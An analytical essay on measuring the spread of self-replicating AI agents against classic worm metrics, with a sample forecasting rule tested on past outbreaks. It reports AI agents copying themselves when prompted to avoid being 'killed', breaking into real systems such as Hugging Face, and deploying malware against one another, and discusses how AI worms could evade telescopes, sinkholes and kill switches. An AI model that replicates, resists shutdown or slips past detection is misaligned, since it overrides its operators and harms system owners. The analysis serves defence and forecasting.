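Researchers developed their measures of worms and botnets for programs that behave much the same on every machine. All copies of Code Red sent out random probes, and all copies of WannaCry checked a domain before spreading. An AI agent can behave differently on each machine, so several of these measures fail for AI systems. Those that depend on what the creators did or what the victims lost carry over with little change.

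### What counts as one copy

Counting infected machines means treating each machine as either having the program or not, but the parts of an AI agent can be spread over several machines. In the worm Guan and colleagues designed, captured machines with GPUs run the model, and weaker machines send it queries.

In a hypothetical case, a similar worm has been inside a company for a week. It has also sent the staff emails containing hidden instructions, which any AI email assistant that reads them will pass on.

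| What somebody might count | Number | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| Complete sets of model weights | 6 | Four GPU machines that run the model, and two file servers that only store it |
| Infected machines | 40 | The same six, plus 34 ordinary computers, four of them switched off |
| Running agents | 54 | Six on each GPU machine, and one on each of 30 ordinary computers |
| Copies of the prompt | 500 | Staff mailboxes |

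The worm made more than 50 copies of itself if we count agents or prompts, but not if we count weights or machines.

A clean-up also affects the counts differently. Suppose staff switch off the four GPU machines. The agents on the 30 ordinary computers keep running, but they can't choose actions without a model. The number of working agents falls from 54 to zero, although all 40 machines still have the worm. If somebody then switches a GPU machine back on without cleaning it, the agents could start working again.

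The best unit for measuring spread is probably a machine with at least one working replica, meaning an agent that can get answers from a model and act on them. The company in the example had 34 such machines. The other units are easier to inflate or misread. An agent can start ten more agents on the same machine in seconds. Finding a file of public weights is weak evidence of spread, because many people have the same file lawfully. A prompt in a mailbox may never reach an assistant that obeys it.

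A rule should also specify which model has to move. In Zhou and Freeman's test, the worm set up a small model on each device while a larger model directed it from a separate server. A successful trial could therefore count as a worm on eight devices or as no copies of the larger model.

### What telescopes and sinkholes would miss

A network telescope detects only machines that contact unused addresses. An agent that finds its next target in the files of the machine it is on may never contact one. The Morris worm and Stuxnet also chose their targets, so this weakness isn't new, but it would matter more with AI. Guan and colleagues' worm needed hundreds of calls to its model for each target, and few attackers would make that many for an address picked at random.

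Even random probes would be hard to detect if they were slow. If an agent probed one random address every five minutes, the San Diego telescope would need more than two and a half days for a 95% chance of recording at least one probe, compared with 77 seconds for a machine sending ten probes a second.

Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, reports that a malicious agent has already searched the internet for exposed language models to hijack and use to mine cryptocurrency. A network telescope could record such a search if the agent scanned for its targets, but not if it looked them up in a public index of internet-connected servers.

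A sinkhole needs an address that the copies contact and that defenders can take over. If the copies get their answers from models on captured machines, there may be no such address. Guan and colleagues write that "no single point of control can be taken offline" (quoted by Clark in *Import AI 467*).

Agents that use a company's model do contact one place at every step, so the company's logs are the nearest equivalent of a sinkhole. They are also more detailed, because they include what the agent wrote. But a company can miss incidents in its own logs. By 30 July 2026, Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems. The scan, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts. In August, staff found a fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR, and the company widened its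 search to about 481 million transcripts. The first scan had missed at least a quarter of the incidents, even though Anthropic had all the records and knew what it was looking for.

Outsiders can't repeat such a search, so any answer based on it would depend on the company's honesty as well as its skill. People run open-weight models on their own machines, so there are no company logs to search. The sites that host the weights can count downloads, but most downloads come from ordinary users.

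Decoys are probably the best replacement for both instruments. Defenders could set up badly protected machines with GPUs, which a worm with its own weights needs, and record what breaks in. This would show that the worm exists and how it behaves, but not how many machines it has.

Two teams could estimate the total number of infected machines by comparing lists, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking some fish and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. If one team finds 40 infected machines, the other independently finds 50, and 10 are on both lists, the estimate is 40 × 50 / 10 = 200. The estimate will be too low if both teams are more likely to find machines with careless owners.

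### Cutting off an agent and cleaning up a worm

The 90-day cut-off test suggested for Conficker works only if the infected machines need an operator to send them something before they can do anything new. An AI agent can choose its next step without orders, so silence from the person who launched it shows very little. But the agent needs a model, and whoever supplies the model may be able to stop the agent.

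*Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers agents, like those people run with the open-source framework OpenClaw, that copy only the few text files that define them and rely on somebody else's model. It warns that these agents could be about as hard to shut down as computer viruses.

An agent that needs one company's model may be easier to stop. The company could close the accounts the agent uses, and every copy would stop at its next step, including copies that nobody had found. Conficker's defenders had no such simple way to stop every copy. But the company would have to recognise the accounts first, and the copies might switch to another company's model or an open one. The agent's text files would also stay on the machines, so a person could restart it with a new account. Judges should therefore count a closed account as a cut-off but still test whether the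 agent revives.

No company can cut off access to open weights. Zhou and Freeman note that a worm could download its weights again from a public site, so deleting them from every infected machine would leave that source available. The site could remove the model, but anyone who already had the files could upload them elsewhere. Landymore reports in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, thinks it will soon be impossible for anyone to stop a rogue AI.

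Persistence then depends on whether owners clean machines faster than the worm infects new ones. If a worm built on small models doubled every four days without any cleaning, in line with Zhou and Freeman's estimate, owners would have to clean about 16% of the infected machines *every day* to keep the number level. Conficker infections fell by only about 0.9% a week in the median country, net of new infections. The comparison is rough, because Conficker had stopped growing by then and few people thought it urgent. Even so, it helps explain why Anthropic wants people to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

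The clean-up test carries over to AI systems, since a fall of 90% from the peak means the same thing for any program. The test requires counting the machines with working replicas, which will be harder than counting the machines infected with Conficker was.

### Hardware as a limit and a warning sign

Code Red could run on any machine it could infect. An AI worm may reach many machines too weak to run its model. Hardware therefore limits how many copies of the model can run, but not how many machines the worm can use.

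The limit is strictest for the largest models. Nolan reports that some are thought to have more than five trillion parameters and have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. Even at half a byte each, five trillion parameters would take up 2.5 terabytes.

Transfers this large may also reveal a worm. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that experts think moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Watkins, thinks it is not currently feasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself.

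At 100 megabits a second, the 2.5-terabyte model would take more than two days to copy, and the 119-gigabyte model that Air and colleagues' agents installed would take more than two and a half hours. Saxton ran a one-billion-parameter model from a 768-megabyte file, which would take about a minute to copy. Traffic is therefore a good warning sign only for large models. A worm that downloads its weights from a public site is also harder to notice, because developers download weights from such sites every day.

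Small models can also fail at simple tasks. Saxton put his on a cheap computer with four gigabytes of memory that controls some of the devices in his house. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices, and it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and doesn't exist. He tested only one very small model, for one evening, but the result suggests why a model small enough to run on a household device may fail at a long series of steps.

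Forecasters can check whether a claim is plausible by working out how much hardware it would require. If somebody reports a million working copies of a model, and each copy needs two high-end GPUs, a judge should ask where the two million GPUs are. A report of a million infected machines would be easier to believe, because many machines can share one copy of the model. This check would steadily weaken as small models improved.

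### Patches and kill switches

Guan and colleagues point out that patching stopped earlier worms because each had a fixed set of exploits. A patch against a worm like theirs closes one route but may leave others open.

Suppose a machine has three weaknesses and the worm has a 44% chance of exploiting each, which was the success rate per attempt in the experiment. If the chances are independent, the worm gets in 82% of the time. Patching one weakness lowers this to 69%, and patching two lowers it to 44%. A worm with only one exploit could not get in at all once the owner patched the flaw it relies on.

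Patching still works, but an owner has to do much more of it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a worm like this could keep running after its attacker had gone, but defenders can still cut off its routes by patching, dividing a network into separate parts, cancelling stolen passwords and isolating infected machines. None of these measures requires knowing exactly how the worm will attack.

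A judge therefore shouldn't treat the release of a patch as a sign that an AI worm is under control. A better test is whether new infections have stopped on machines with a specified set of defences.

AI could also help defenders. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and fix weaknesses, and Clark imagines people releasing agents that act as the internet's "white blood cells". But if those agents spread by themselves, they would be worms too. Their owners could lose control of them, as Shoch and Hupp lost control of their worm, and a judge would have to distinguish helpful infections from harmful ones.

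Kill switches are less reliable when copies can change. Hutchins's domain worked as a kill switch because each copy of WannaCry made the same check. Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes rewrote its own code, so a stop command that worked on one copy might not work on its descendants. Before a judge accepts that a kill switch works, somebody should test it on copies from several generations and several places.

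Shared weights might give defenders a new kind of kill switch. If text on a decoy machine causes one copy to stop, the same text may well stop other copies that use the same model. None of the three replication experiments tested this, and the text might not work on a copy that had changed its model.

Evidence that creators tried and failed to stop their software is as useful for AI as it was for the Morris worm. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's restrictions on its package server failed to keep its agents off the internet.

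### Deciding which agents are descendants

Mirai's descendants could be recognised by their shared code, but a shared model and harness are poor evidence that two AI agents are related. Thousands of unrelated projects may use the same open weights. The harness may be just as common, since Air and colleagues used Codex CLI and Qwen Code CLI, which are both open source.

A parent and its copy can also run different models, as when Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen's weights. Air and colleagues warn that an agent might deliberately substitute a model that is cheaper to run. It might also use distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one.

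The instructions can change too. *Personality self-replicators* warns that evolution could make the problem grow quickly. If copies alter their own text files, the alterations that help them spread will become more common. People had to write Mirai's new versions, but these agents might produce their own. A fingerprint like the one in Mirai's scans could then disappear within a few generations.

A better test would count a program as a descendant if an agent already in the lineage installed it without a person's help and it can install further copies. The second condition excludes ordinary cases, such as a chatbot that a coding agent sets up for a customer. The lineage would end wherever a person took the files and built a new agent from them, as people did with Mirai's code.

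This test needs records of each installation. Stuxnet kept a list of the machines it had passed through. The systems that agents attack may keep logs, but an agent with administrator rights could delete them. Without these records, a judge can say that two agents are similar, but not that one came from the other.

### Who made it, who launched it and what it did

Attributing a worm usually means finding the people who wrote and released it. With an AI agent, the company that trained the model may have no connection to the person who launched the agent, and the agent may do things that neither asked for.

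Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that Xudong Pan of Fudan University and his colleagues tested 32 models, and that 11 copied themselves after prompts like "prevent yourself from being killed". The prompts gave the models an aim but not a method, so the copying was neither spontaneous nor simply the result of an order to replicate.

In a test by Anthropic, the agents had a much more ordinary job. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes three instances of one Claude model that each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Their goals conflicted, and they deployed self-replicating malware against one another. Malware copying itself is different from agents copying themselves, but a question about "self-replicating software created by AI" might cover both.

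| Case | Who trained the model | Who launched the agents | The instructions | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues' four-machine chain | Alibaba | Palisade Research | Break in and install a copy | Broke in and installed copies |
| Pan and colleagues' tests | Various developers | The researchers | Prompts such as avoiding being "killed" | 11 of 32 models copied themselves |
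| Anthropic's coding test | Anthropic | Anthropic | Move a shared program to another language | Deployed self-replicating malware |
| The attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI | Solve hacking exercises | Broke into another company's systems |

Anyone asking about "creators' control" has to specify whether they mean control by the model's developer or by the person who launched the agent. A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, so the question is almost trivial for developers of open-weight models. It is much more informative to ask whether the person who launched an agent can still stop it.

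How quickly investigators can identify the person behind an AI agent depends on the model it uses. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company has account and payment records, although the details in them may be false or stolen. If the model has open weights, investigators have to rely on the slow methods they used for worms.

Anyone judging an agent's own conduct needs its instructions and a record of its actions. They should distinguish between agents that copied themselves because they were told to, those that did so as a step towards another task, and those that did so after someone had told them not to. Only the last case clearly shows a system acting against the people who launched it.

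### Whether an AI replicator is just better malware

Many security specialists think that self-copying AI is malware with better tools. Watkins worries more immediately about attackers who use AI than about systems "roaming the internet". In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) calls the threat "less novel than it seems". The Dispute Index records objections to Zhou and Freeman's experiment from Kurtzer and the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, instead took Zhou and Freeman's post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

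This view fits the evidence so far. In all three replication experiments, people launched the agents and told them to spread, and Air and colleagues accept that current systems may have no lasting motivation to copy themselves. Standard defences also work against the usual routes of spread. If this continues, the measures used against worms will need better tools but not new ideas.

METR has examined a different possibility, in which agents support themselves. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, an AI-written summary of that work, these agents could earn significant revenue from crimes such as scams and get access to large numbers of GPUs. METR thought it would probably be impractical for the authorities to shut down hidden groups of them.

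Most measures used against worms would not work on an AI agent that rents its computers. The agent does not break into machines, so there is no infection to remove and no vulnerability to patch. It also does not scan for machines to infect, so a network telescope would not detect it, and the owner of the hardware would see it as an ordinary paying customer.

Paying for hardware may be a serious obstacle, though. Air and colleagues put the rent for smaller models' hardware at $1 to $2 an hour, so each replica would have to earn about $9,000 to $18,000 a year to keep running, and more to pay for another copy. Scammers' earnings suggest people can make this much, but none of the three experiments tested whether an agent could do so for months without help while banks and hosting companies tried to stop it.

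METR has also given less priority to a specific evaluation threshold for this threat and now concentrates on more basic abilities, such as adaptation and general autonomy. Forecasters therefore have less direct evidence about the threat, but the decision is about what to test first and doesn't mean that METR considers the threat unrealistic.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether agents will be able to keep running without an owner and without stealing computers. The malware view is the better guide to what has happened so far, but a judge who relied on it alone could find no infected machines and wrongly conclude that nothing had spread. A question about self-supporting agents should instead be settled by whether a hosting company, a court or the police has confirmed that an agent used money it had earned to pay for its own computers for, say, 30 days.

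Damage estimates apply to both worms and AI agents, because losses can be counted the same way whether a worm or a scam caused them. Attributing losses to AI agents may be hard, since scam victims rarely know whether a person or an agent wrote the messages.

| Measure | What it assumes | Whether AI agents fit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators' failed attempts to stop the software | Somebody tried, and left evidence | Yes | Carries over |
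| Count of infected machines | One machine has the program or doesn't | Only partly, since the model may be elsewhere | Works if changed to machines with a working replica |
| Network telescope | Copies probe random addresses | Often not | Mostly fails; use decoys and compare independent lists |
| Sinkhole | Copies contact an address that defenders can take over | Not if they run on captured hardware | Fails for open weights; a company's logs can replace it for hosted models |
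| Cut-off test | Copies need orders to do anything new | No | Fails; ask whether the supplier of the model has cut off access |
| Clean-up test | Somebody can count infections over time | Yes, with difficulty | Carries over if the count does |
| Release of a patch | The worm has a fixed set of exploits | No | Fails; ask whether machines with named defences still get infected |
| Kill switch | Every copy makes the same check | Not if copies rewrite themselves | Weak unless tested on several generations |
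| Shared code as a test of lineage | Related programs share unusual code | No, since models and harnesses are public | Fails; trace which agent installed which |
| Damage threshold | Victims can report losses and link them to the program | Yes for worms, less so for scams | Carries over, with doubts about the cause |
| Attribution | The people who wrote the program also released it | Often not | Works if split into developer, launcher and the agent's conduct |

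## Trying out a resolution rule on past outbreaks

No single measure can show that a program is beyond its creators' control, so a resolution rule has to combine several. Testing a draft rule on past outbreaks is an easy way to find its faults.

### A sample rule

This rule is only an illustration, and other people could reasonably choose different numbers.

1. **Size.** At least 50,000 machines were running the program at the same moment without their owners' permission. A machine counts only if its copy could still spread or take orders. Addresses seen in one day or less can stand in for machines. Versions that other people build and run don't count.
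2. **Survival.** At least 50,000 machines were still running it between 180 days and two years after the first documented attempt to remove it, stop its spread or cut it off from its controllers. An accidental shutdown counts as an attempt.
3. **Control.** There is evidence that the creators couldn't stop the program, or could have stopped it and chose not to. If they send no orders for 90 days while it keeps spreading, that is enough. Creators who are still directing the copies don't meet this condition.
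4. **Measurers.** Two organisations that collected their data separately each support the count in condition 1. One is enough for condition 2.

The judge answers yes if all four conditions hold, and no if the evidence shows that one of the first three failed. If no condition has clearly failed but a count or a second measurer is missing, the judge annuls the question and does not score any forecasts.

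Without the last sentence of condition 3, every profitable botnet would meet the condition, because the operator of a rented botnet also chooses not to stop it. Condition 4 is more lenient about the later count because organisations lose interest in old malware, as Jisc did with Conficker.

### The verdicts on six outbreaks

| Outbreak | 50,000 live machines at once | 50,000 after 180 days | Creators unable or unwilling to stop it | Two measurers | Verdict |
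|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | No, probably a few thousand | No, nearly gone in two days | Yes, their warning came too late | No systematic count | No |
| Stuxnet | Probably, about 100,000 seen over ten weeks | Not measured | Yes, they lost their servers in August 2010 | Symantec only | Annulled |
| Conficker | Yes, millions of active addresses | Yes, over 300,000 addresses with version C alone in December 2009 | Yes, no new orders after April 2009 | F-Secure and SRI | Yes |
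| Mirai, original operators only | Yes, 200,000 to 300,000 | No, they had abandoned it | No, Jha could still direct the bots | A network telescope and Level 3 | No |
| WannaCry | Yes, about 230,000 | Not measured | Yes, months of silence while it spread | Kryptos Logic only | Annulled |
| PlugX | Yes, at least 90,000 addresses a day | Not measured | Yes, they gave up the server | Sekoia only | Annulled |

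Only Conficker resolves to yes under the rule. The Morris worm could hardly have met the first condition, which requires 50,000 machines, because the internet had only an estimated 60,000 in 1988.

A judge can easily count too many independent measurers. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009) describes six Conficker sinkholes run by organisations in the working group. All six received traffic from domain names that the group had registered together, so a gap in the registrations would have affected the whole count. A judge should treat them as one measurer. The San Diego network telescope was independent of them because it didn't rely on the domain names. On 23 October 2008, about four weeks before the worm appeared, CAIDA began using it to record the kind of scanning Conficker did.

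A news report that repeats a figure doesn't count as another measurer either. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* gives a peak of 600,000 infections, but it is quoting Antonakakis and colleagues. Judges should also use the date of the count rather than the date of the article. Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* reported in January 2011 that millions of infected machines were "still out there", based on a report that the Rendon Group had finished in June 2010.

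### The two hardest entries

The first question is whether Conficker's author was unable or unwilling to stop the worm. In April 2009, the author sent version E to machines with version C, and could probably have sent them a file that removed the worm instead. Machines with older versions were harder to reach because the working group was blocking the domain names they contacted.

iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* reports that the group considered keeping the author from gaining control of the botnet its biggest success. That supports *unable*. The Rendon Group's observation that the author didn't seem to try very hard supports *unwilling*. Condition 3 accepts either, so the entry is a yes, but the verdict doesn't settle which is true. If the rule accepted only creators who were unable to stop their software, the judge would have to annul the Conficker question,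 and none of the six outbreaks would get a yes.

The result for PlugX depends on the date from which survival is counted. If Sekoia's takeover of the abandoned server in September 2023 was an attempt to stop the worm, PlugX survived it, since at least 90,000 addresses a day were still contacting the server about six months later. But Sekoia only monitored the infected machines during those months and did not clean them.

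It makes more sense to start the 180 days from the removals, which began in the United States in August 2024. The last American warrant expired on 3 January 2025, according to the Department of Justice. No account of the operation gives a worldwide count from 180 days after either date.

PlugX probably survived. The addresses that Infosecurity Magazine reports for the ten-country campaign were only about 6% as many as contacted the server in a day, and the FBI's removals were on a similar scale. But the judge would have to estimate how many infections remained, which somebody should have measured.

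### Changing the conditions

| Change to the rule | Verdicts that change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 machines instead of 50,000 | None | The Morris worm still fails on survival, and the missing counts are still missing |
| 30 days instead of 180 | None | Same |
| All versions of Mirai count | Mirai, from no to annulled | The telescope data end too early |
| All versions count, and 30 days | Mirai, from no to yes | The data cover the shorter period |
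| $1 billion in damage instead of the first count | Conficker, from yes to annulled unless a sound cost estimate exists | Head counts don't show cost |
| Creators must be *unable* to stop it | Conficker, from yes to annulled | Nobody knows why the author went quiet |
| No second measurer needed | None | Stuxnet, WannaCry and PlugX still lack a later count |
| No later count and no second measurer needed | Stuxnet, WannaCry and PlugX, from annulled to yes | Both gaps are gone |

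The size threshold matters least. If it were 5,000, nobody could say whether the Morris worm met the first condition, but the worm would fail the second anyway.

Shortening the wait from 180 days to 30 would change only the date on which Conficker resolves to yes. Thirty days after the working group announced itself, Conficker's author was still upgrading infected machines, so condition 3 would have delayed the answer until July 2009, only about a month earlier than under the 180-day rule.

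Counting all versions has a larger effect on Mirai. Jha couldn't withdraw the code he had published, so the third condition is now met, and the peak rises to 600,000. By his account, internet providers had begun cleaning up by 30 September 2016. If the 180-day wait starts then, it ends on 29 March 2017. The telescope study ends 29 days too soon, on 28 February, when about 100,000 devices were still scanning. Its data easily cover a 30-day wait.

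This version of the rule needs the two-year limit. Without it, a judge could use Aisuru's 300,000 devices in 2025 as evidence that a botnet from 2016 had survived.

If the rule included a damage threshold, Conficker, the only outbreak that resolves yes, would no longer do so unless someone had published a cost estimate for it with a method that others could check. The threshold wouldn't settle the WannaCry question either. WannaCry probably caused more than $1 billion in damage, but the judge would still need to know how many working copies remained six months later.

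The last two rows of the table show that Stuxnet, WannaCry and PlugX each lack two inputs. Dropping either requirement alone doesn't change the result, so someone who tested them one at a time could wrongly conclude that the second measurer doesn't matter.

### The AI experiments and the attack on Hugging Face

This rule shouldn't return "no" for the three replication experiments, because they lack most of the inputs it needs. The researchers ran them on machines they owned or rented, so there were no unwilling owners to count.

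Guan and colleagues' network had only 33 machines. The worm copied itself through about five generations on average and seven at most, which is good evidence that replicas can make more replicas. But the researchers didn't intervene during the seven-day runs, so they didn't test whether the worm could survive attempts to remove it. They also wanted it to spread, and only their own team measured it. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* mentions a public simulator of a worst-case outbreak, but a simulated count can't supply the missing evidence.

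The experiments would come closer to meeting a rule with a smaller threshold. *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold, required a chain of only three computers, with the AI on each one putting AI software on the next against its owner's will. Air and colleagues later produced a chain of four, which was long enough, but they had rented the machines themselves.

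The attack on Hugging Face involved an unwilling owner, so the rule is more informative here. OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines. This is far below even 5,000, let alone 50,000, so the question resolves to no.

Lowering the threshold to 40 machines would change the first entry to a yes, even though no one has reported a working replica on any of those machines.

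The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gives larger numbers, but they don't belong in the size column either, because they are counts of agents, not machines.

Even with a suitable threshold, the survival entry would still be blank because day 180 is not until 1 January 2027. The count starts on 5 July 2026, when OpenAI first took the compromised package server offline.

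Outsiders have checked only part of this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices and covers events from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI stopped the tests a week later, on 20 July, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of what its agents did inside its systems after 13 July. The agents probably did stop, since OpenAI controlled the computers they ran on, but under the rule somebody else would have to confirm it.

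### Wrong answers to guard against

If the rule counts machines too loosely, it can resolve to yes because of harmless leftover copies of a worm. WannaCry, for example, would easily pass the survival test if the rule counted every machine that contacted its kill-switch domain, even though the copies on those machines quit as soon as the domain responded.

Ignoring all abandoned malware would be a mistake too. Aimé and Meslay warned that a dead botnet "might not be truly dead". In SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*, Sekoia says that someone who didn't own the PlugX server could still command the infected machines by intercepting their traffic. The sample rule therefore depends on whether a copy can still spread or take orders, not on whether its creators still use it.

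The survival condition can also make the answer no for software that people stopped quickly by luck. If somebody had counted WannaCry's working copies in November 2017 and found 20,000, the answer would have been no, as it would for a worm whose creators had switched it off on purpose. But WannaCry was still spreading fast when Hutchins stopped it by accident.

A second question would cover such cases: "Did at least 50,000 machines run the program before anyone used a working method to stop it?" For WannaCry, the answer would be yes. The threshold would have to be lower for the Morris worm because the internet was much smaller then.

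Missing measurements are harder to fix afterwards. Manifold's rule allowed a yes on overwhelming evidence even if nobody had seen the chain directly, but it had no provision for cases where nobody had looked. A no could therefore mean either that AI hadn't spread this way or that nobody had noticed. Annulling the question avoids that false no, but questions about malware that is hard to observe will be annulled more often. A forecaster who learns only from resolved questions will therefore see too few quiet outbreaks.

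The best remedy is to arrange the measurements before the question opens. The question's writer could ask two organisations to publish counts on fixed dates, including day 180, and name a replacement in case one stops publishing. For Mirai, one more month of telescope data would have been enough.
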